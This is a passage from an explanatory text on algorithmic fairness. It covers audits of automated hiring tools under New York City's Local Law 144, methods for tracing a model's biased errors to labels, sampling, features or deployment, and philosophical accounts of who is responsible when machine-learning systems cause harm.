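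The published audits are often weak. Of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 75% used data from real applicants and 16% used test data. Some of the test data consisted of randomly generated scores, and one set produced identical selection rates for every group. The law also lets auditors pool applicants from several employers. Four companies, including JetBlue and Pfizer, appear to have published results from the same analyses. In 62% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not tell which job the software was for, so a reader could not repeat the job-by-job analysis that exposed the problem at pymetrics. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules do not specify whether an auditor should examine the software alone or the whole hiring decision.

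Even so, 53% of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the finding in *Null Compliance* that nearly all individual ratios were above 0.8, because each audit reports ratios for many groups and combinations of groups. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it failed a tool.

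Enforcement has been weak too. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the department's enforcement work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. According to DLA Piper, 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the department. The department had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Timko and Schmidt, who write for DCI, a firm that sells these audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer.

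*Null Compliance* describes the department as having no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller concluded that it has this power and rarely uses it. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and cited limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to find out why so few people complain, to look for violations beyond those in complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

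The department has since gained a new commissioner, more money and more staff. In a November briefing, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Stricter enforcement would probably produce more audits, but not necessarily more revealing ones. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's sample calculation appears to merge data from different jobs and even different employers. An employer could therefore follow it exactly and publish an average like the one that pymetrics passed.

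## Finding the stage that caused a harm

Someone who finds that a system serves one group worse has to work backwards from the harm to the choice that produced it. Black and colleagues recommend that the team guess at a cause, change that part of the pipeline, measure the harm again, and repeat until the result is acceptable. Each guess has to explain how that part of the pipeline could produce the harm. In their classroom study, students looking at a child welfare tool blamed its harm to Black communities on its use of only three racial categories (White, Black and Other), but that doesn't explain why the tool would treat Black families worse.

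The table lists eight steps, with a result from each that would point to a particular stage. Any of these results can mislead.

| Step | Result | Stage it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Define the harm and the true outcome | The outcome that matters is not the one in the records | Choice of label |
| Recompute results by group | The gap is concentrated in people who are rare in the training data | Sampling |
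| Re-check a sample of labels independently | Labels are wrong more often for one group | Labelling |
| Add data for the group | Its error falls | Sampling |
| Try other labels | The gap changes sharply | Choice of label |
| Add features | The group's error falls | Choice of features |
| Retrain with different random starts | The gap changes size or direction | Training, often on too few cases |
| Compare the model's output with people's decisions | The gap appears only in the decisions | Use |

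### Measuring the harm

A useful definition of the harm specifies the error, the group affected, the comparison group and the source of the truth, for example "among patients whose later scan showed the disease, the model missed 30% of women and 15% of men". Students who studied housing in Black and colleagues' class named "price discrepancies" as the harm, without saying which group these hurt or which group it was compared with. The most common mistake is to treat the recorded label as the truth, because that rules out a faulty label before the search begins.

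Recomputing only accuracy for each group can mislead. Suppose a model detects 80% of ill people and clears 90% of healthy people in each of two groups. Its accuracy is 85% in a group where half the people are ill and 89% in a group where a tenth are, although its error rates for ill and healthy people are the same in both. This is another reason to compare false negative and false positive rates separately.

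Comparing only the usual groups may also miss the largest gaps. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) examined a model that detects enlarged hearts on X-rays, and found larger gaps between groups discovered from the data than between groups defined by patients' records. Accuracy in the discovered groups ranged from 61% to 92%. Part of that spread probably reflects the condition's prevalence, which ranged from 8% to 61%, and only one group had a significantly different AUC. Testing 17 groups at the usual 5% significance level should produce about one false alarm, so a gap found this way needs confirming on new cases.

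Re-checking labels works best when the new assessors have evidence that the original ones lacked. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) describes how doctors may test one group less often than equally ill patients from another. If untested patients are recorded as healthy, a second doctor reading the same files will have no test result to contradict the label. The developer has to arrange tests for some of those patients, or at least compare testing rates between the groups.

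Software can help choose which labels to re-check. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) studied images in which annotators had outlined an object, such as a mole. They trained several models so that each image got a prediction from a model that had never seen it, then counted the points where the prediction confidently contradicted the outline. Comparing the counts by group suggests which group's labels are worse and whether annotators drew the outlines too wide or too tight. They treat the counts as indirect evidence because the model itself may make systematic mistakes about one group.

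### Changing one thing and retraining

Before collecting more data for a group, a developer can train on a quarter, a half and then all of the cases already available, and plot the group's error each time. If the error is still falling at the end, more cases of the same kind will probably reduce it further.

Adding data from another source is a less reliable test because it changes the population as well as the number of cases. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) trained models on 1,000 intensive-care patients from one US hospital and then added 1,000 from another, using 12 hospitals in all. On average, the best addition raised accuracy for Black patients by 4.2% and the worst lowered it by 4.1%. Choosing the hospital with the most patients from the group or the most similar hospital did not reliably help. Some of the variation may be chance,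 because at one hospital only about 1.5% of patients were Black, or roughly six people in a test set of 400.

*The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) reports an even larger contrast for one hospital. Adding data from three well-chosen hospitals cut its accuracy gap between groups from 33 percentage points to 5, while adding a mixture widened it to 41. A shortage of data may therefore still be the cause of a gap even when adding data fails to narrow it.

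Trying other labels is quick if the records already include them, and in the health study it almost doubled the Black share of the patients selected. But it can give false reassurance if all the labels share a flaw. Adding a feature can also mislead, because it may improve predictions of the recorded label while worsening predictions of the true outcome, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved. The developer therefore has to judge the new feature against the true outcome.

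Retraining shows whether there is a stable gap to explain. Training a neural network starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different models. If one run has a gap of nine points and the next a gap of one, a search for its cause in the labels may be a waste of time. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, varied the training data as well. They typically trained 101 models, each on a random resample of the same cases, a technique called bootstrapping. They then measured self-consistency, the probability that two of the models agree about a given person. If $B_0$ of $B$ models refuse someone and $B_1$ approve them, it is

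$$1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}$$

If 90 of 100 models reach one decision about a person and 10 reach the other, self-consistency is about 0.82. With an even split it is just under 0.5, so the decision depends on which model the organisation happened to keep. For one type of model trained on the COMPAS data, nearly a quarter of people had a self-consistency close to 0.5.

When Cooper and colleagues looked at many models together instead of one, most of the gaps between groups on standard datasets shrank to a few percentage points or disappeared. This is a good reason not to diagnose a gap from a single model. It does not excuse a gap in the model a bank uses, because that is the model applicants face. Models can also all make the same wrong predictions, for instance when they are trained on the same faulty labels.

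Finally, the harm may arise after the model has produced its score. Suppose a model recommends 40% of each group for a loan, and staff approve only recommended applicants, 90% of them in one group and 70% in the other. The approval rates are then 36% and 28%, and no change to the model would fix the cause. Staff may have had good reasons for some refusals, so the bank also needs to know whether similar borrowers repaid their loans. Equal approval rates can also hide a biased score if staff are correcting for it, and the bias will reappear in the decisions when the bank automates their job.

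### Splitting a group's error into noise, bias and variance

Adding features, choosing a more flexible model and adding data each reduce a different part of a group's error. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, separate these parts:

$$\text{error}_g = \text{noise}_g + \text{bias}_g + \text{variance}_g$$

"Bias" here means statistical bias, which is how far the typical prediction is from the best possible one, whether or not the difference harms anyone.

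Suppose many members of group $g$ have identical loan files and 70% of them repay. The best possible score for them is 0.7. Even that score has an average squared loss of $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$, called the noise, because the files contain nothing that distinguishes those who repay from those who default. If models trained on different samples give these people an average score of 0.5, the bias is $(0.7-0.5)^2 = 0.04$. If the individual models' scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance is $0.1^2 = 0.01$. The total loss is 0.26, and most of it would remain however much data the bank collected.

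| Part | What it means | How to estimate it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | People with the same features have different outcomes | See how often very similar people have different outcomes | Record more features |
| Bias | Even the average of many models is off | Compare models of different flexibility on the same data | Use a more flexible model |
| Variance | The prediction depends on which cases were in the training data | Retrain on resampled data and measure how much the predictions differ | Collect more cases from the group |

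Yes-or-no decisions need an adjustment, because disagreement between the models can lower the error. Where most of the models differ from the best possible decision, those that disagree with the majority get it right.

Chen and colleagues also fit a curve to a group's error as its number of training cases, $n$, grows:

$$\text{error}_g(n) = \alpha n^{-\beta} + \delta$$

The first term shrinks towards zero as $n$ increases. The constant $\delta$ is the noise plus any bias that more data of the same kind cannot remove.

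They tried this on Adult, a set of US census records, with a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. Increasing the training data from 1,000 people to 10,000 cut the gap between men's and women's false negative rates by 40%. The fitted curves suggested that unlimited data would still leave gaps of about 4 percentage points in the false negative rate and 8 in the false positive rate. The false positive gap was already about 8 points with the data they had (11.1% for men and 3.3% for women), so collecting more data would probably not reduce it.

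Noise is the hardest part to estimate. One method, which compares each person with their nearest neighbours in the data, gave estimates of 10–19% for men and 4–7% for women, which would explain much of the difference in error between the sexes. Another gave an estimate of at most 4% for men, which would leave most of the difference unexplained.

To decide which features to add, Chen and colleagues looked for groups in which the gap between women and men was unusually large. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of the high-earning women and 16% of the high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed 54% of the high-earning women and 46% of the high-earning men. They suggest that more detailed categories of managerial job might help, but they did not test this.

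The split measures noise, bias and variance against the recorded label, which seriously limits its use for tracing a harm. A model that perfectly copies prejudiced ratings can have none of the three. Chen and colleagues exclude biased labels from their study, so a developer should check the labels before relying on the split.

### Two systems with the same error

The numbers in this example are invented. A clinic uses one model to detect skin infections in photographs and another to predict which patients need urgent follow-up. Each model makes errors on 30% of patients over 75 and 12% of other patients. The clinic measures error against the findings of doctors who re-examined a separate sample of patients. It then doubles the number of patients over 75 in the training data, and later doubles it again.

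| Over-75s in the training data | Infection detector's error | Follow-up model's error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 22% | 30% |
| 2,000 | 18% | 30% |

The detector's error falls by eight points with the first doubling of the data and by four with the second. If the improvement keeps halving, the next doubling will bring the error to 16%, and it will eventually level off at 14%. A shortage of cases would then explain about 16 of the original 18 points of difference. The clinic also finds that the detector's labels are wrong about equally often for both age groups, and that retrained versions disagree less as the data grow. Both findings are consistent with a sampling problem. Three measurements are too few to confirm the shape of the curve, so the clinic should check that 4,000 cases bring the error close to 16%.

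For the follow-up model, the flat curve means that more of the same data will not help, but it does not prove that the labels are wrong. The clinic would see the same curve if the model lacked an important feature or was too simple. Further tests on the over-75s can separate these explanations:

| Test | If the labels are wrong | If a feature is missing | If the model is too simple |
|---|---|---|---|
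| Original labels that the doctors overturn | 27% | 3% | 3% |
| Model's error against the original labels | 8% | 29% | 29% |
| Error with a more flexible model | 30% | 30% | 17% |
| Error after adding whether the patient lives alone | 30% | 18% | 30% |

Suppose the clinic gets the results in the "labels are wrong" column. The model has learned the original labels well, but whoever assigned them marked many urgent cases among older patients as routine. The clinic needs new labels, as in the hiring example, where adding more women's résumés did not improve the model. If the doctors had overturned only 3% of the labels, relabelling would have wasted money.

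A falling error curve can also mislead. If the clinic had measured error against the original labels, the follow-up model's error might have fallen as the data grew because the model was learning the mistakes in those labels more accurately.

### Which flaws in the data do most damage

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, published in 2025, tested this by deliberately damaging standard datasets. The researchers used five tables of records and two collections of medical images. To create under-representation, they removed some or all of a disadvantaged group from the training data. To create label bias, they changed some or all of the group's positive labels to negative. They left the test data unchanged and trained each model ten times. The table gives the gap between the groups' true positive rates, in percentage points, for five of their eight comparisons.

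| Dataset and groups | No damage | Whole group removed | 20% of positive labels flipped | All positive labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), men and women | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| NIH (chest X-rays), men and women | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin conditions), light and dark skin | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |
| Folktables (employment), white and other | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| COMPAS (reoffending), white and Black | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |

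Label bias did the most damage. Removing a group often made little difference, presumably because a rule learned from one group worked about as well for the other. That will not hold where the groups' cases look different, as with the Hyderabad bridegrooms. The test data were unbiased only in the sense that no bias had been added to them; the COMPAS labels, for instance, still come from arrests.

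Flipped labels did more damage when the data contained strong proxies, the researchers' term for features that reveal a person's group (not measurable stand-ins for a construct). They trained a second model to predict the group from the other features. Its AUC was above 0.93 on Adult and NIH but below 0.7 on Folktables and COMPAS, where flipped labels did much less harm. When the other features don't reveal who belongs to a group, a model cannot easily learn a harsher rule for that group.

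Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, describe a similar result for medical images. They mislabelled 25% of one group's positive cases as negative and found no significant loss of accuracy where the AUC for guessing the group was below 0.9. Above that level, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy as its members became easier to identify.

In six of the eight comparisons with 20% of labels flipped, the gap was smaller when the disadvantaged group was left out of training than when it was included. This is weak evidence for leaving a group out, since only one of those differences was more than twice its standard deviation. The researchers' practical advice, to use good data on a group for testing first when such data are scarce, is sounder.

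They also propose a "data bias profile", a short summary of a dataset that requires no clean labels. It records three numbers:

1. Representation is the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's. Adult is 68% men and 32% women, which gives 0.36.
2. Separation compares how well a model trained on the data ranks positive cases above negative ones in each group and across the groups. Label bias should make the disadvantaged group's cases harder to rank, which raises this number.
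3. Proxy strength is the AUC for guessing the group from the other features, 0.93 for sex in Adult.

Representation is more lopsided in Folktables (a score of 0.78) than in Adult, but the proxies are weaker (0.68). Flipped labels did far less harm in Folktables than in Adult, whereas someone looking only at representation would have expected them to do more.

In tests, each number responded mainly to the flaw it was meant to detect, although the separation score barely changed on COMPAS. The profile has no thresholds for when a score is too high. A high separation score may also mean that one group's outcomes really are harder to predict, so the profile is better for choosing what to check next than for reaching a conclusion.

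### Modelling how the labels went wrong

A developer who knows how a label went wrong can build that knowledge into training. Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025), in *ProbLog4Fairness*, do this with a programming language for rules that hold with a given probability. For a group with biased labels, the rules amount to this equation:

$$P(\text{recorded positive}) = (1-p)\,h(x) + q\,\big(1-h(x)\big)$$

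Here $h(x)$ is the model's probability that a person with features $x$ is truly positive, $p$ is the chance that an annotator marks a true positive as negative, and $q$ is the chance of the reverse mistake. Training adjusts $h$ until the right-hand side matches the records. If annotators marked 42% of people with certain features as positive, $p$ is 0.3 and $q$ is zero, the model estimates that 60% of them are truly positive. Other rules can describe distorted features or historical bias, though for historical bias the developer has to decide what a fairer world would look like.

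They tested the method on records of 856 students. In an earlier experiment, researchers had primed annotators to be biased against male students and had them predict who would pass an exam. The real results were also known. When trained on the annotators' predictions, the method predicted the real results better than the other fairness methods they tried. The other methods looked better when judged against the annotators' predictions, so a developer without the exam results would have chosen the wrong method.

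$p$ and $q$ cannot be estimated from the records alone. The same 42% fits $p=0$ with 42% truly positive, $p=0.3$ with 60%, or $p=0.5$ with 84%. Adriaensen and colleagues therefore recommend estimating the rates from background knowledge or from a small sample that has both recorded and true labels. In their simulations, small errors in these estimates did little harm. The test on students assumed that the rates were known, so it shows how the method performs under favourable conditions.

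### When the cause stays unclear

When a model has several faults, one can hide the benefit of fixing another. Suppose a group has too few cases in the training data and some of their labels are wrong. Adding data alone might lower the group's error rate from 30% to 28%, and correcting the labels alone might lower it to 26%, but doing both might lower it to 15%. A team that tries one change at a time and undoes each one that gives a disappointing result would reject both, so it should try promising changes together.

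Some faults enter at more than one stage. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), a study of mammograms, found that subgroup results differed depending on whether the decision threshold was chosen with clean or biased labels. Correcting the training labels may therefore achieve little if the team still sets the threshold with the biased labels.

Without any measure of the truth, a team may be unable to tell from the data which stage caused a harm. Jones and Glocker point out that opposing causal explanations can fit the same dataset equally well. For example, a group may have fewer recorded cases of a disease because doctors are missing illness or because the group is healthier. Raising the group's scores would correct the harm in the first case but cause unnecessary treatment in the second. When nobody can collect better evidence, a team can still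 state its assumption and show how the results change under other assumptions. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues did this by simulating crimes that the arrest records miss.

A hospital or auditor without the training data can recompute results by group, compare scores with staff decisions, and alter one input at a time, as Collier did at St George's. These checks can show whether the harm comes from the score or from how staff use it, but usually not whether a bad score comes from missing cases, wrong labels or a poor modelling choice, because that requires retraining the model or inspecting its labels.

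Even investigators with access can examine too little of the pipeline. In the Upstart case, they searched only for better combinations of features. Black and colleagues think tools for examining the whole pipeline might have led the investigators to an acceptable model sooner.

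## Deciding who is responsible for which stage

Tracing a harm to one stage narrows down who could have prevented it, but does not settle who was at fault or who should put it right. "Responsible" has several meanings, and an organisation that confuses them may punish someone who followed reasonable instructions, or excuse itself because nobody meant any harm.

### Causing a harm, being to blame, answering for it and repairing it

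In the clinic example, the follow-up model learned from wrong labels for older patients. The annotators helped cause the harm, since the model would have behaved differently with other labels. They may not be to blame if they were following written instructions to treat confusion as a normal part of ageing. The clinic's medical director never saw a label, but she has to answer for what happened by explaining it to patients and the regulator. The clinic may also have to repair the harm by recalling the patients the model missed, even if nobody there did anything wrong.

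*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, distinguishes causing harm from being morally responsible for it. A laboratory scientist who drops a tube of poison because a fly gets in her eye causes her colleagues' deaths. If she drops it because she wants them dead, she is also morally responsible, which means that others would be justified in blaming or punishing her, though they don't have to. The chapter also describes role responsibility, the duties that come with a position, such as checking the tubes for cracks. Someone who neglects such a duty can be to blame for harm that another person's action triggers.

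Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, adopt the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which a person or organisation must explain itself to a "forum", such as a regulator or a court, that can question, judge and possibly penalise it. Rejected applicants who never learn that software scored them cannot act as a forum, so someone else has to ask questions for them. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, argues that the people who contribute to a failure should be the ones to answer for it. Otherwise the threat of being held accountable gives the wrong people a reason to be careful.

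The duty to repair a harm can fall on another party. Cooper and colleagues distinguish accountable parties, who step forward to answer for the harm, from liable ones, who compensate the victims. Strict liability, for example, requires compensation without proof of fault. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that focusing only on who must pay overlooks other valuable parts of responsibility, including the duty to explain.

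### When someone who contributed is to blame

*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) gives the usual test. People are morally responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions helped to cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. For a pipeline, the test has three conditions: contribution, control and knowledge. People often excuse themselves by claiming that one of these was missing.

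The excuse about contribution is "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have", which is often true in a large organisation. A data scientist who chose medical cost as a label could say that any colleague would have done the same. But each colleague could say this too, so accepting the excuse would clear everyone. Thompson therefore counts an action as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it had no other action been enough to produce that outcome. He also recommends describing the outcome narrowly. It may be impossible to say who made the software unfair, but much easier to say whose job it was to compare its scores with patients' diagnoses.

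People who say they had no choice usually mean that every option was unattractive. A developer whose manager insists on a release date can still put in writing that nobody has tested the model on older patients. Her limited options affect what she is to blame for, but she is still responsible for choosing among them.

Ignorance is an excuse only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. A manager can be responsible for a mistake she did not foresee if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. What a competent person should know also changes over time. Before 2019, someone who trained a model on ProPublica's two-year file could say that nobody had reported the missing cutoff, but that excuse is much weaker now that Barenstein has reported it.

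Often, the people closest to a fault do not meet all three conditions:

- **Collection.** The people who assembled the tobacco litigation archive contributed to the faults in RVL-CDIP, but had no reason to expect that anyone would train software on it. The researchers who turned it into a benchmark knew its origin and could have warned users. A developer who now applies it to insurance documents also has control, and can read the published criticism.
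- **Labelling.** Annotators contribute directly but usually control neither the instructions nor the time they have for each case. The organisation that commissions the labels controls both and can have a sample re-checked.
- **Choice of target.** The vendor of the health software chose to predict cost and had national data with which to check that choice. The hospital could not change the label, but it decided to enrol patients by the score and could have compared the score with its own diagnoses.
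- **Training.** The developer controls almost everything. When few people knew that compression could affect groups unequally, a developer might reasonably have missed it. One who compresses a model today without repeating the group tests has a poor excuse.
- **Testing.** The vendor knows how it tested the model, and the deployer knows which people it will use the model on. Each can therefore be at fault for not telling the other.
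- **Use.** Managers choose the threshold and can compare outcomes across groups. A nurse or loan officer may be free to override a score but not know what it predicts or which groups it serves badly.

### The problem of many hands

Thompson (1980) described this problem in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to software. One can set out the argument as follows:

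1. A person is to blame for a harm only as far as their own conduct meets the conditions for blame.
2. A harm caused by a complex system results from the conduct of many people.
3. Each of them made only a small mistake, or lacked control over the others' work or knowledge of it.
4. The blame that individuals deserve may therefore add up to much less than the harm seems to call for, or to nothing at all.

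Thompson argues that blaming only the organisation does not solve the problem because it either treats all members as equally guilty or excuses them all. Blaming only individuals can punish people who could not have prevented the harm. It can also let a leader "take responsibility" without suffering any consequences.

Machine learning involves more people. Cooper and colleagues point out that different teams may define the task, choose the model, train it and monitor it. Many teams also start with a model that another company has trained, which is itself the work of many people. If that company did not specify suitable uses, it may share the blame for a bad one. Even so, Cooper and colleagues think tracing such harms is a technical challenge that people can address.

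The third step of the argument is the easiest to dispute. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* discusses the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had not checked them, and the designers had not fitted lights in the captain's cabin. Several people were to blame, but it was hard to work out what each was to blame for and how much. Good records would make this much easier in a pipeline.

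*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that a risk can arise from the way components interact rather than from any one supplier's decision. For instance, a vendor might ignore very small changes in a blood reading because they are usually noise, while a hospital rounds its readings to whole numbers. Each step could be harmless alone, but together they might erase the only early sign of a rare illness. If neither organisation could reasonably have known what the other did, neither is to blame, though both may have to answer for the harm and help repair it.

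Nissenbaum described three further barriers to accountability: people treat faults as inevitable "bugs", people blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership while denying liability. Cooper and colleagues show how statistics can support the first two. If a tumour detector is right 94% of the time, as promised, its developers can describe every missed tumour as an expected error. But people decided that 94% was good enough, and they could have checked whether the errors fell mainly on one group. Cooper and colleagues also cite Northpointe, which answered the charge of bias by pointing out that different mathematical definitions of fairness conflict. Someone still has to choose which definition to satisfy and defend that choice.

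### The responsibility gap

With many hands, there may be too many people to blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that with learning machines there may be nobody. His argument has five premises:

1. It is just to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives.
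2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. If a candle burns a house down in normal use, the person who lit it is responsible. If it explodes, the manufacturer is.
3. A learning machine's behaviour depends on its examples and surroundings as well as its original program. What a neural network has learned is spread across its internal numbers, where nobody can read it directly. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can therefore fully predict what it will do.
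4. Human supervision is often impossible, because the machine is too fast, has more information than its operator, or works where no expert is available.
5. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

Matthias concludes that for a growing class of machine actions, it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible. In one example, a lift that keeps adapting to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, and the company loses a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation.

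The third premise fits the lift better than it fits most models used for lending, hiring or medicine, which stay fixed between updates. Developers can test these models on thousands of cases before anyone relies on them. Matthias considers such evidence insufficient, because knowing that 97% of lifts work well does not guarantee that a particular lift will. This is a reasonable point about single errors, but bias is a pattern across many cases, so a test on many cases can reveal it. A developer who cannot predict one applicant's score can still find out that the model rejects qualified women twice as often as qualified men.

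The best-known reply is that people chose the data, the target and the use, and can answer for those choices. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* compares them to a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver can't control the car during the seizure, but knew the risk and decided to drive. Similarly, an organisation can be responsible for a model's mistakes if it knew, or should have known, what kinds of mistakes were possible.

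Matthias's example of a lung cancer detector supports this reply. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant more false alarms. He thinks the programmer did the best anyone could. That may be true, but it is a judgement about a human choice, which other people can examine. He also accepts that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling its lifts without adequate warnings.

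The reply is weaker in three situations. One is unforeseeable harm, where the chapter accepts there may be a gap. The lost early sign of a rare illness might be an example.

Someone can also take a reasonable risk that turns out badly. The driver seems blameworthy because driving was reckless. But suppose a hospital tests a detector on its own patients, finds that it misses fewer tumours than doctors do in every patient group, and then uses it. The hospital has not been reckless. When the detector misses a tumour, the hospital should explain the error and help the patient, but it is hard to see what it should be blamed for.

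The reply also works less well when the person who makes the choice is not the one who knows the risk. The chapter names the user as the most obvious person to hold responsible, giving as examples a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and the occupant of a self-driving car. A nurse who must use software that the hospital bought did not choose it and may have no way to learn its error rates. People did choose the data, target and use, but deciding which of them is responsible raises the problem of many hands again.

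The chapter also argues that a gap would not necessarily be a moral problem. If the aim of blame is to prevent a repeat, a programmer may be able to achieve that by fixing the software, without anyone being punished. This assumes that somebody looks for the fault and has a reason to fix it. At St George's, people who knew of the bias left it in place. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls writers who think the gap cannot be closed "fatalists" and those who think existing institutions can cope "deflationists". For a fixed model that its developer can test, the deflationists have the better case, provided somebody has the duty to test it.

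### Measuring how much turned on one person

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a way to measure one part of this. They ask how many other things would have had to be different before the outcome depended on a particular person. If $k$ is the smallest number of such changes, the person's degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters could have changed the result alone, so $k=0$ and each scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, one voter's choice would matter only after five others had switched, so $k=5$ and each supporter scores 1/6. Someone whose action was not a cause scores 0.

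In one example, three reviewers all stay silent about a faulty model, and the company releases it. Their scores depend on how many objections were needed to stop the release. The last column assumes that each reviewer independently has a 40% chance of noticing the fault and objecting.

| Objections needed to stop the release | Other changes needed ($k$) | Score of each silent reviewer | Sum of the scores | Chance of stopping a faulty release |
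|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 1 | 3 | 78% |
| Two | 1 | 1/2 | 1½ | 35% |
| Three | 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 6% |

The responsibility scores need not add up to 1. When any one reviewer could have stopped the release, each is fully responsible for it in this sense, and the others' silence is no excuse. Letting any one reviewer stop a release also makes the fault most likely to be caught, but it makes it easier for one mistaken reviewer to block a good model.

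Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, to allow for what people knew. A person's degree of blame is their expected degree of responsibility, calculated before they act:

$$\text{blame} = \sum_{s} P(s) \times \text{degree of responsibility in situation } s$$

Here $P(s)$ is the probability that the person assigns to situation $s$. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one rifle holds live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a blame of 1/10.

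Suppose a reviewer can stop a release alone, expects her colleagues to stay silent, and sees a 20% chance that the model will harm patients. Her degree of blame for that harm is 0.2. If she had read the results for each group, she might have put the chance at 90%, which would raise her blame to 0.9. Chockler and Halpern leave open whether to calculate blame from what people believed or from what they should have believed. If her ignorance was negligent, the relevant figure is 0.9.

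By design, the measure leaves out people's intentions and the alternatives they had, so it cannot determine who is morally to blame. A junior reviewer and a chief executive get the same score if either could have stopped the release, even though the reviewer might have lost her job for doing so. The score also depends on which events the analyst includes and which changes they consider realistic.

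People's ordinary judgements follow Chockler and Halpern's measure to some extent. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which members of a group counted triangles. A version of the measure was better than two alternatives at predicting how participants assigned responsibility. One alternative was based only on whether the result would have changed without that person, and the other on how far the person's count was from the right answer. The experiments did not involve AI, so they provide little evidence about how people judge someone who relied on software.

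### How people pass responsibility along

Developers often accept that a system could do harm but think preventing it is someone else's job. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. One researcher who worked on a general method for improving models compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment that a customer uses to make gun barrels. Another engineer built machine translation demonstrations from existing components. He did not take full responsibility for the software he had borrowed, expected the next engineer to know about bias, and placed final responsibility on the client who deployed the service.

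Engineers nearer the customer could see the possible harms more clearly, but their companies sometimes kept them away from users. A technical lead whose company sold virtual reality software to defence clients said programme managers acted as a buffer and that he should not be involved in conversations with customers.

Widder and Nafus trace this partly to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts so that nobody has to understand the whole. Modularity makes large projects manageable, but it also encourages engineers to see only their own part as their responsibility. The engineers' position is partly reasonable, since the author of a general tool cannot foresee every use. Widder and Nafus therefore ask engineers to take responsibility for their relationships with the people before and after them in the chain, rather than to anticipate every harm. The translation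 engineer, for example, could have told users that he had not tested for bias.

*Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), another interview study, also found that developers who were committed to preventing harm passed the main responsibility to users. They thought of harm mostly as physical injury, which would exclude an unfair loan refusal. These interviews show how some developers reason but don't establish how common that reasoning is. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) repeats the point that people take responsibility only for components under their direct control, but it relies on Widder and Nafus, so it is not separate evidence.

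The client at the end of the chain may be unable to take on the responsibility that others leave to it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* explains that suppliers may not disclose a risk they know about, probably for commercial reasons, or may not know they have created one. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) adds that poor records make it hard to find where the failure occurred or who can fix it. It calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each participant can plausibly blame another.

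The person using the system can also be blamed. *No One to Blame* (2026) sets out nine conditions under which accountability for AI fails, including shifting blame to the AI system or to its end users. Cooper and colleagues describe the "human user as scapegoat", where a manufacturer says that someone misused a product even though its interface or instructions were unclear or misleading. Their example is Tesla and accidents involving its Autopilot driving feature.

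Drivers are not employees, so the Tesla example is only indirect evidence about frontline staff. But staff are exposed to the same risk because they take the last visible action before the harm. For instance, police investigators who act on a wrong facial recognition match make the arrest themselves. An investigator who was trained to make further enquiries before an arrest but skipped them would be at fault. If nobody provided that training, whoever should have provided it bears most of the fault. Staff also have some duties of their own, as the Commission for Racial Equality told St George's.

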